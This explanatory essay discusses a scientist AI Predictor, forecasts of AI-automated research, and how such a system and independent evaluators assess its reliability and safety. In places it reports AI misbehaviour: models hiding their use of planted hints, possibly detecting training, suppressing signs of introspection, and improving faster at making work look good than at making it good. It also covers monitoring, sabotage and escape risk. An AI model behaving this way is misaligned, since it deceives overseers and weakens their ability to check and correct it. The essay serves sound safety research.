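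The estimate was already that close in the summer. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic thought it plausible in the private version that the overall figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models of 15 July had crossed the threshold, although most of the researchers involved leaned towards thinking they had not.

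The threshold also requires a counterfactual. Progress has to be twice as fast as both the fastest extended rate Anthropic observed without significant help from AI and the rate it would expect today without that help. The first rate comes from old records, but the second, like the 0.3, is an estimate for a world with the cause removed. The two comparisons can give different results. On METR's rough figures, 1.9 is close to double the earlier pace but only about 1.6 times the 1.2 that the company might have reached without AI. The rate without AI becomes harder to estimate as AI does more of the work.

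A forecast-based threshold can also undermine itself. Suppose Anthropic expects progress of 2.1 times the baseline if it changes nothing, and 1.8 times if it adopts the required measures, because they slow its researchers down. If "expect" means what will happen after the measures take effect, the expected figure is 1.8 and the threshold isn't met. Then there are no measures, progress goes back to 2.1, and the threshold is met after all. To avoid this, the policy would have to specify that the forecast is for a world without the measures:

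$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{rate} \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{no new measures})\big] \ge 2$$

The loop may be mild in practice, since keeping logs and testing models needn't slow research much. It would be serious if crossing a threshold triggered a pause.

"Expect" has a second ambiguity. A forecaster who gives even odds to 1.5 and 2.7 has a mean forecast of 2.1 but sees only a 50% chance of reaching 2. The threshold's wording doesn't specify which of these counts. If Anthropic asked a scientist AI for the forecast, the scaffold would have to use one or the other, and that could decide whether the threshold was met.

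### What forecasts about AI have already changed

The redactions are the clearest sign that information about AI progress affects that progress. Anthropic told METR that they were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." The withheld material included forecasts of future models' results. Anthropic evidently believes that publishing such information would change what its rivals do, which is some evidence of an effect, though it doesn't measure the effect.

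Predictions that AI will automate research probably make that outcome more likely by attracting investment in chips. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz reads the company's original filing as a plan to have AI improve AI and a warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it fails. He puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. But this is one commentator's interpretation, and Anthropic would need much of that computing power just to serve its customers.

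A forecast can also help to make itself false. Brinsa reports that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, warned in September that AI was doing more and more of the work of creating its own successors, and urged the industry to ease off. If the industry listened, his forecast would be less likely to come true. According to Mowshowitz, METR's assessment led many people to expect faster progress. He wants Congress to study the unredacted version, but it's too early to know whether any law or budget will change as a result of the assessment.

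A forecast can influence AI systems in a third way, through their training data. LawZero mentions a finding by Anthropic that AI models trained on text about undesirable behaviour become more likely to behave that way. A widely reported forecast that AI systems will deceive their supervisors by 2028 is such text. Developers collect the newspaper articles that repeat it, and the next models learn from them.

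LawZero's Predictor should be fairly safe from this, since its dataset would record only that somebody published the forecast. Other companies' models learn from ordinary text and lack this protection. LawZero gives no figure for the size of the effect, and a single forecast is a tiny part of a training set. The risk is greater if a scientist AI publishes thousands of answers about how AI systems misbehave. Developers could reduce it by filtering those answers out of their training data, while regulators and engineers could still read them. When a question is about AI misbehavior, the scaffold's harm check would have to consider how the answer might affect future AI models trained on it, possibly years after its release.

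### What happens if this law passes

Policy questions need separate treatment because a law is both a cause and a piece of evidence. Suppose a legislature is considering a law to limit automated AI research. Fast and slow progress over the next year are equally likely, and legislators are more willing to act if progress is fast:

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the law passes | 80% | 20% |
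| Chance that AI does most AI research, with the law | 70% | 10% |
| The same chance without the law | 90% | 30% |

The law lowers the chance of automation by 20 points in either case. Setting the law by hand leaves the odds of fast progress at one half, so

$$P(y \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{law})) = 0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.40$$

and the figure without the law is 0.60. But someone who merely learns that the law has passed should also infer that progress was probably fast:

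$$P(y \mid \text{law}) = 0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.58$$

Learning that the law failed gives a probability of automation of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.42. Anyone who compares 0.58 with 0.42 will conclude that the law makes automation more likely, when it actually makes it less likely.

Decision markets, in which people bet on what will happen if a government takes a certain decision, have this problem. If the government doesn't take the decision, the organisers cancel the bets and return the money. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed choosing policies by comparing the prices. Bettors who want to make money will push the prices to 0.58 and 0.42, because those are the right odds for bets that count only if the law passes or fails. Comparing these accurate prices therefore gives backwards policy advice.

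Defenders of these markets can reply that the difference in prices matches the law's true effect if bettors know everything the legislators know when they vote. If progress were already known to be fast, the prices would be 70% with the law and 90% without it, and the 20-point difference would be the law's effect. This works if the market stays open until the vote and the legislators have no secret information. But if a company has redacted the evidence on its progress and briefed the legislators privately, bettors still learn something new from the law's passage.

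Cancelled bets also let traders manipulate the odds cheaply. A company that opposes the law could bid up the price of "automation if the law passes" to 80%. If this deters the legislature from passing the law, the company gets its money back. A partial remedy is to let a lottery make the decision in a small share of cases and pay out only on those. Legislators' motives then can't bias the odds, and every bet has some chance of costing money. This resembles the random erasures of the counterfactual oracle. A city could try it with parking rules, but no parliament will pass a national law on AI by lottery.

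A scientist AI has no money at stake, so it has no financial reason to lie. But it still confuses evidence with effect if the scaffold puts "the law has passed" into its context as a fact. Which calculation it should use depends on who is asking. An investor who will buy or sell after the vote needs 0.58, while a legislator deciding how to vote needs 0.40.

The system's answer also influences the vote. If the scaffold publishes 0.40 with the law and 0.60 without it, supporters will quote the difference and the law may become likelier to pass. That alone doesn't make either number wrong, because each already takes the outcome of the vote as given. Other reactions can. Laboratories that read the forecast might rush their largest projects through before the law takes effect, which could raise the figure with the law from 0.40 to 0.50. The scaffold therefore has to set two things at once:

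$$Q\big(y \mid \mathrm{do}(\text{law}),\ \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q} = q)\big)$$

LawZero would have to extend the Predictor's training from released numbers to laws. The Predictor would also have little data to learn from, since no country has records of a law on automated research that passed after a scientist AI's forecast.

"The law passes" could also describe several different events. A law that passes narrowly after a disaster may be strictly enforced for a year and then not at all, while one with broad support may last. An intervention that sets the vote without changing public opinion describes a law that the public may not support. To get a useful answer, a ministry should ask about a version with a stated budget, start date and enforcer.

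### Four ways to ask, and who chooses

For the 2028 question, a user could ask for a probability with the system removed, a probability under a stated release policy, both probabilities and the difference between them, or the range of probabilities over the possible releases.

| Way of asking | Answer | Good for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| System removed | 0.3 | Studying what would happen without it | Describes a world that nobody will live in |
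| Stated release policy | 0.6 | Budgets and preparations | Out of date when the policy or its users change |
| Pair with difference | 0.6 and 0.3, a difference of 0.3 | Deciding whether to deploy or restrict the system | Sensitive to what would replace it |
| Range over releases | 0.4 to 0.7 | Plans that must work whatever the system publishes | Can be too wide to use |

The minister should ask for the probability under a stated policy. For an inspection programme that will run for years, a range of probabilities may be even more useful. The programme is worth running at any probability above 0.35, and the whole range lies above that, so the minister can go ahead without knowing what the scaffold will release or who will react. The range must cover only releases that the operators might really make. If it also covered wild or false forecasts, it might run from 0.1 to 0.95, and the minister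 could not use it to decide.

The two probabilities are most useful for questions of responsibility. Worlds in which AI would take over most research even without the system have a probability of 0.3, so they can make up at most half of the 0.6 probability of a takeover with the system in use. If that takeover happens, there is therefore at least a 50% chance that it would not have happened without the system. A regulator could use that figure when deciding whether LawZero should answer laboratories' research questions or only check their agents.

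Whoever chooses among these wordings gains influence without changing any of the probabilities an honest Predictor gives. A laboratory that wants to avoid regulation could quote the 0.3 and omit its condition. The law's opponents could ask what will happen "given that the law passes", get 0.58 against 0.42, and claim that the law would backfire.

A user can also change the forecast a great deal by choosing what counts as research. If people at Anthropic still wrote as much code as they used to and AI wrote the rest, Kwa's figure would imply that AI writes seven-eighths of the code, and by that measure AI would already do most of the work. METR's finding about the most important parts of model training implies that it does not.

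Anthropic's threshold is a real case of one organisation controlling most of these choices. The company defined a doubling and clarified the definition in April 2026, in what it called a minor update. It then judged that it had met the threshold and decided which evidence outsiders could publish. METR's access was a check on this, and its reviewers disagreed publicly. In May, METR (2026) had already objected that an Anthropic survey of model use gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of how the company had framed the questions. But the public can't check Anthropic's forecasts for future models, which METR saw but could not publish.

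LawZero requires audited criteria for the scaffold's choices, but these don't help when users write the questions. When a user asks about AI and law, the scaffold could add a standard set of answers, including the forecast under the current release policy and the effect of an intervention that sets the law. Somebody with no stake in the result should choose that set and its definitions before anyone sees the numbers. Readers could still quote only the figure they liked, but their opponents could cite the others.

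## Asking the system how reliable and safe it is

A ministry that plans its budget around a scientist AI's forecasts will want to know how far to trust them, and the cheapest way to find out is to ask the system. If the forecast is a 3% chance that a bank fails, the ministry could mean any of these questions:

- How close is the 3% to the ideal posterior, the answer a perfect reasoner would give from the same prior and data?
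- How often are such forecasts right? Do about three in every hundred banks with a 3% forecast fail?
- Would putting the system into use cause a named harm, such as a wave of bank failures?

The answers can differ. If the data contain no trace of a fraud that many banks share, the Predictor can match the posterior exactly while 10% of such banks fail. A forecaster that gives every bank the industry's average failure rate can be right on average but far from the posterior for any particular bank. Even an accurate forecast can be unsafe, because it can start a panic.

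A system that leaves itself out of its model of the world can't answer questions about its own reliability or safety as asked. Its theories don't include the system, so in them it has no error rate and switching it on has no effect. The designers have to make an exception to this exclusion, as they do when the guardrail drops the premise that nobody reads the answer.

### Estimating the ideal answer

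LawZero's approach to the first question needs only a small exception, because it concerns a mathematical quantity, not a machine. Once the prior and the dataset are fixed, $P_n(y \mid x)$ is a definite number, although nobody can compute it. "The posterior probability that this bank fails is below 5%" is therefore true or false in the same way as a claim about the trillionth digit of π. Bengio and colleagues count such statements among the truths that training should teach the Predictor, even when $y$ is something nobody can observe, such as a banker's intentions.

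Suppose $Q$ gives a 3% chance that the bank fails and a 92% chance that the posterior probability of failure is below 5%. The 3% reflects what the data leave uncertain about the bank. The other 8%, the chance that the posterior is 5% or higher, is due only to the network's limited computation, since an ideal reasoner would know the posterior and answer 0% or 100%. The scaffold can vary the threshold to get a range. If $Q$ gives 4% for "below 1%" and 98% for "below 10%", it gives a 94% chance that the posterior is between 1% and 10%.

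The scaffold can also leave a safety margin. If $Q$ is within $\delta$ of the posterior, then

$$Q(y \mid x) \in (\ell + \delta,\; h - \delta) \;\Rightarrow\; P_n(y \mid x) \in (\ell, h)$$

If $\delta$ is two percentage points, a scaffold that requires the posterior to be below 5% would accept only answers below 3%. Bengio and colleagues assume that $\delta$ shrinks with training for most of the questions the system normally gets.

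The Predictor's estimate of the posterior comes from the same network as the forecast, so the two can share errors. If training has left $Q$ treating an auditor's resignation as unimportant, $Q$ will underestimate the chance that the bank fails and will also be too confident that the posterior is low. Suppose 10% of its answers are badly wrong. If a check catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 5% of the good answers, about 1% of the answers that pass would be badly wrong. If the check shares the network's errors and catches only 20% of the bad answers, that figure would be about 9%.

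The self-estimates can still expose some mistakes. Suppose $Q$ gives the bank a 3% chance of failing but an 80% chance that the posterior is above 10%. The second answer implies an average posterior of at least 8%, which conflicts with the first. The scaffold could then withhold the forecast. A network that makes the same mistake in both answers would pass this test.

### Löb's theorem and a weaker kind of trust

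Mathematical logic limits how far a reasoner can vouch for itself. Let $T$ be a consistent formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules, that is strong enough for arithmetic, and write $\Box\varphi$ for "$T$ proves $\varphi$". It seems harmless for $T$ to accept that whatever it proves is true, or $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that $T$ can prove this only for statements that it can prove anyway:

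$$\text{if } T \vdash \Box\varphi \to \varphi, \text{ then } T \vdash \varphi$$

The proof uses a self-referring statement:

1. Construct a statement $\psi$ that $T$ can prove equivalent to "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$".
2. If $T$ proves $\psi$, it also proves "if $T$ proves $\psi$, then $\varphi$". It can verify its own proof of $\psi$, so it proves $\varphi$. $T$ can follow this reasoning, so it proves $\Box\psi \to \Box\varphi$.
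3. Adding the trust assumption $\Box\varphi \to \varphi$ gives $\Box\psi \to \varphi$, which is equivalent to $\psi$. So $T$ has proved $\psi$.
4. $T$ can verify that proof, so it proves $\Box\psi$, and therefore $\varphi$.

If $\varphi$ is "0 = 1", a system that trusted its own proofs on every subject would prove that 0 = 1.

Löb's theorem is about formal proof. If a Predictor estimates that 97% of its answers are close to the posterior, it hasn't proved anything, so the theorem doesn't rule out that estimate or make it wrong. The theorem would matter if LawZero wanted a proof checker to certify its own soundness or that of a successor that uses the same axioms.

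Logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in a 2016 paper of that name, is a closer model for a system that reports probabilities. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them each day as a theorem prover settles more statements. The probabilities act as prices in a market where the traders are fast computer programs. The inductor sets prices so that no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. Any lasting pattern of errors that a fast program could spot would give some trader such profits, so the errors have to fade.

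Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an inductor's beliefs about its own current prices become accurate, except when a price is too close to the limit in question. They also prove a form of self-trust. Writing $M_t$ for the prices on day $t$, it is roughly

$$M_t\big(\varphi \mid M_s(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p \qquad \text{for a later day } s$$

If an inductor learns that another month of computation will raise its probability for a conjecture above 90%, it should give the conjecture at least about 90% today. This avoids Löb's problem because the inductor never concludes that its later probability must be right. The exact theorem uses a slightly blurred threshold and holds only in the limit.

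For a scientist AI, the posterior is like a later self with unlimited time to think. If a Predictor learns that the posterior for the bank's failure is above 10%, it should raise its own estimate to at least 10%. But the guarantee applies to an algorithm that uses traders who bet against its estimates. That algorithm is far too slow for practical use, and the guarantee doesn't limit how long a bad pattern can last. LawZero's training has no such traders, so the guarantee doesn't cover $Q$. LawZero could still let small programs bet against $Q$ on questions with known answers. A program that kept winning would have found a systematic error.

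### What language models can tell about themselves

There is no finished Predictor to test, so the best evidence on self-assessment comes from language models. On Brazilian university entrance exams, *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) found that answers the models rated as having little uncertainty were correct more than 90% of the time, and that accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose. But *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, cites evidence that models are systematically overconfident when asked for their confidence in common ways, and that their self-assessments get worse on unfamiliar material.

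A model can rate its confidence well without self-knowledge. The models in the exam study were less certain about questions they considered difficult, and an outsider can also judge difficulty. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) tested whether models have an advantage in judging their own answers. It trained two models, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B, to predict whether their own answers and each other's were correct on a broad multiple-choice exam. The two models did about equally well at predicting Qwen's correctness, and also at predicting Llama's. The strength of the judging model mattered more than whether it had written the answer.

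Models also have trouble predicting their own behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) compared models' forecasts of their behaviour in a range of tests with what they then did. A correlation of 0 means the forecasts were useless, and 1 means a perfect match.

| Who made the forecast | Information given | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | An abstract description of the behaviour | 0.04 |
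| The model itself | Its own measured history | 0.19 |
| The model itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| A different model, Claude Sonnet 4 | The first model's measured history | 0.28 |

Random measurement noise limits how high these figures could go, but even the best self-forecasts typically reached less than a third of that limit. Models also did no better with their own history than with another model's, so the useful information was in the records and available to any competent reader.

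*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes a way to measure a model's knowledge of itself separately from its knowledge of the subject. Researchers show a model the correct answer to a question, then ask how likely its own answer would be to match. In one example, a model chose the same wrong option five times out of five, so an accurate estimate would have been near zero.

A model's knowledge of its own internal states is harder to test, because the model may infer them from its own text. In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a sentence and then judged their own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Other models judged the writer's temperature from the same sentences. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) concludes from this work that the self-reports relied on surface cues available to anyone.

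In concept injection, researchers add the internal pattern for a concept to a model's computation and ask the model whether it notices an unusual thought. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models can describe such changes correctly, but do so inconsistently and sometimes give made-up accounts. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes an experiment that changed the hidden state at one position while leaving the visible text the same. The experiment identified some internal components that affect whether a model reports the change and others that affect which position it names.

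This is better evidence that some self-reports depend on internal states, but researchers disagree about what it means. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses studies in which models explained their own internal activity better than other models could. It attributes this to architecture, since a model already works with its own internal codes, which another model would have to translate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the overall evidence for privileged access mixed. It also describes tests in which researchers planted hints in a prompt. The models used the hints but mentioned them in only a minority of their written reasoning.

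LawZero's Predictor can return the chain of statements behind an answer. It also has to estimate the probability of each statement, and training penalises chains whose probabilities don't fit together, which should make invented rationales less likely. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could still encode beliefs that it can't express in words.

These results suggest that a Predictor with no concept of "me" would probably lose little by lacking a private view of itself. It could estimate its error rate from records of how earlier versions performed, as an outside analyst would. It might also be safer. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that language models can recognise certain kinds of noise in their internal activity, and mention that models might be able to detect when they are in training.

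### The chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor

For the third question, LawZero relies on its safety theorem about training rather than on the Predictor's predictions about itself. A Predictor counts as dangerous if, under the ideal posterior, its guarded answers would together add more than $A_{\text{safe}}$ to the log-odds of the named harm.

The theorem sorts networks into loss bands, each containing networks with nearly the same training loss. This matters because nearly all random networks are useless, and the share of dangerous ones among them would reveal little about accurate networks. $R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous networks in any band before training, and $C_{\text{bad}}$ limits how much training can multiply it. If $B$ is a band and $\nu_t$ gives the probabilities at training step $t$, then

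$$\nu_t(\text{dangerous}) = \sum_B \nu_t(\text{dangerous} \mid B)\,\nu_t(B) \;\le\; C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}} \sum_B \nu_t(B) = C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$$

If at most two networks in a million are dangerous in any band, and training can raise this share at most 100-fold, then the chance of a dangerous Predictor is at most 0.02% at every step.

The algebra is simple, but the two numbers are hard to find. Classifying even one network as dangerous requires the ideal posterior, which nobody can compute. Finding $R_{\text{shell}}$ would require classifying a large sample of networks in every band, and random sampling won't supply the accurate ones because random networks almost never have a low loss. Finding $C_{\text{bad}}$ requires the same information throughout training.

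Bengio and colleagues use their mental-health chatbot example to show how small $R_{\text{shell}}$ could be. In the example, the guardrail has to misjudge 100 critical replies for each of 100 users. If each misjudgement has a 1% chance and all are independent, the chance of all 10,000 is $10^{-20000}$. Bengio and colleagues don't present this figure as an estimate, and their theorem doesn't assume independence. But the figure depends heavily on that assumption, because one flaw, such as a tendency to rate warm and reassuring replies as harmless, could cause all 10,000 errors. If 1% of the networks in a band had that flaw, $R_{\text{shell}}$ would be at least 1%. They acknowledge in an appendix that dangerous networks may not be so rare if the harmful errors are of kinds that barely affect the training loss.

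Experiments can refute the claim that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small, but they can't establish it. Researchers could train many networks and search narrow loss bands for ones that seem dangerous. If they could somehow examine three million random members of a band and found none, they could be 95% confident that the share of such networks was below one in a million. With a $C_{\text{bad}}$ of 1,000, the bound would still be 0.1%.

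Asking the Predictor adds little to this argument. A dangerous Predictor underestimates harm on the guardrail's questions, and "Would using this system cause bank failures?" is the same kind of question. If 99% of safe Predictors and 98% of dangerous ones answer no, that answer hardly changes the odds that the Predictor is dangerous. A yes would double those odds, so it would be worth investigating. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes a review by Claude of the company's assessment of the risk from its own models. Such a review may find gaps in the reasoning, but Claude's approval is weak evidence that Claude is safe.

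### Checks from outside

Outside checks can do better if they don't share the system's errors. To test how close $Q$ comes to the posterior, researchers could build toy worlds with only a few possible theories, compute the exact posterior by brute force and compare $Q$ with it. Failure would reveal a clear fault, though a network that passed might still do badly in a world with too many theories to list.

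LawZero could measure how often the Predictor's answers are right by keeping some records out of the training data and scoring it on them. It could then correct the published numbers. A common method, temperature scaling, divides all of a model's log-odds by a constant chosen to fit the held-out records. For example, if forecasts of 95% come true only about 81% of the time, dividing their log-odds by two lowers them to about 81%. The correction may fail on new kinds of questions.

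Scoring released forecasts is riskier, because consequence-invariance forbids choosing a Predictor by how its released forecasts turn out. Scoring the Predictor on held-out records of events that happened before release avoids this problem, as does scoring forecasts that the scaffold made but never published.

A second AI system is useful for judging the first to the extent that the two make different errors. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* reports that a separate instance of the same AI helps as a reviewer but has systematic limitations. It adds that AI systems seem to be improving faster at making their work look good than at making it good. A Predictor with a different architecture and different training data would be a better judge, though two Predictors that learned from the same mistaken textbooks could still agree on a wrong answer.

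Inspecting a network's internals can reveal things its answers omit. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) mentions evidence that models may suppress a sign of introspection, but that researchers can still recover it from the probabilities of possible outputs. A similar method might show that a Predictor represents a risk missing from its harm estimate. But researchers have to know what to look for, and failing to find such a risk doesn't rule it out.

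Independent evaluators can combine all these kinds of evidence, but their conclusions depend on what the developer shows them. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in their October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They judged Anthropic's report far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. Examples missing from the public version also made them think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

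Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They judged it independently, but Anthropic had chosen the evidence, so they could have missed whatever the company had overlooked. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted parts of it, though it did neither. METR had much wider access for its November assessment of AI research at Anthropic. It also had the right to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, so the public at least knew that evidence was missing.

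Evaluators also use a system's record in service. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (February 2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because weeks of use had passed without a major incident, although it found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. A short record is weak evidence by itself, because a model with a 5% chance of causing a major incident each week would still have about a 60% chance of getting through ten weeks without one. Harm that builds up slowly, or that nobody traces to the model, wouldn't appear in the record.

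*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests.

A scientist AI would be easier to examine in some ways. It would give the same answer to the same question every time, so evaluators could repeat each other's tests, and its answers would be probabilities they could score. But METR called the risk low mainly because the AI it evaluated was too limited to cause serious harm. Evaluators couldn't count on that for long with a scientist AI, because LawZero wants it to understand the world better than its users do.
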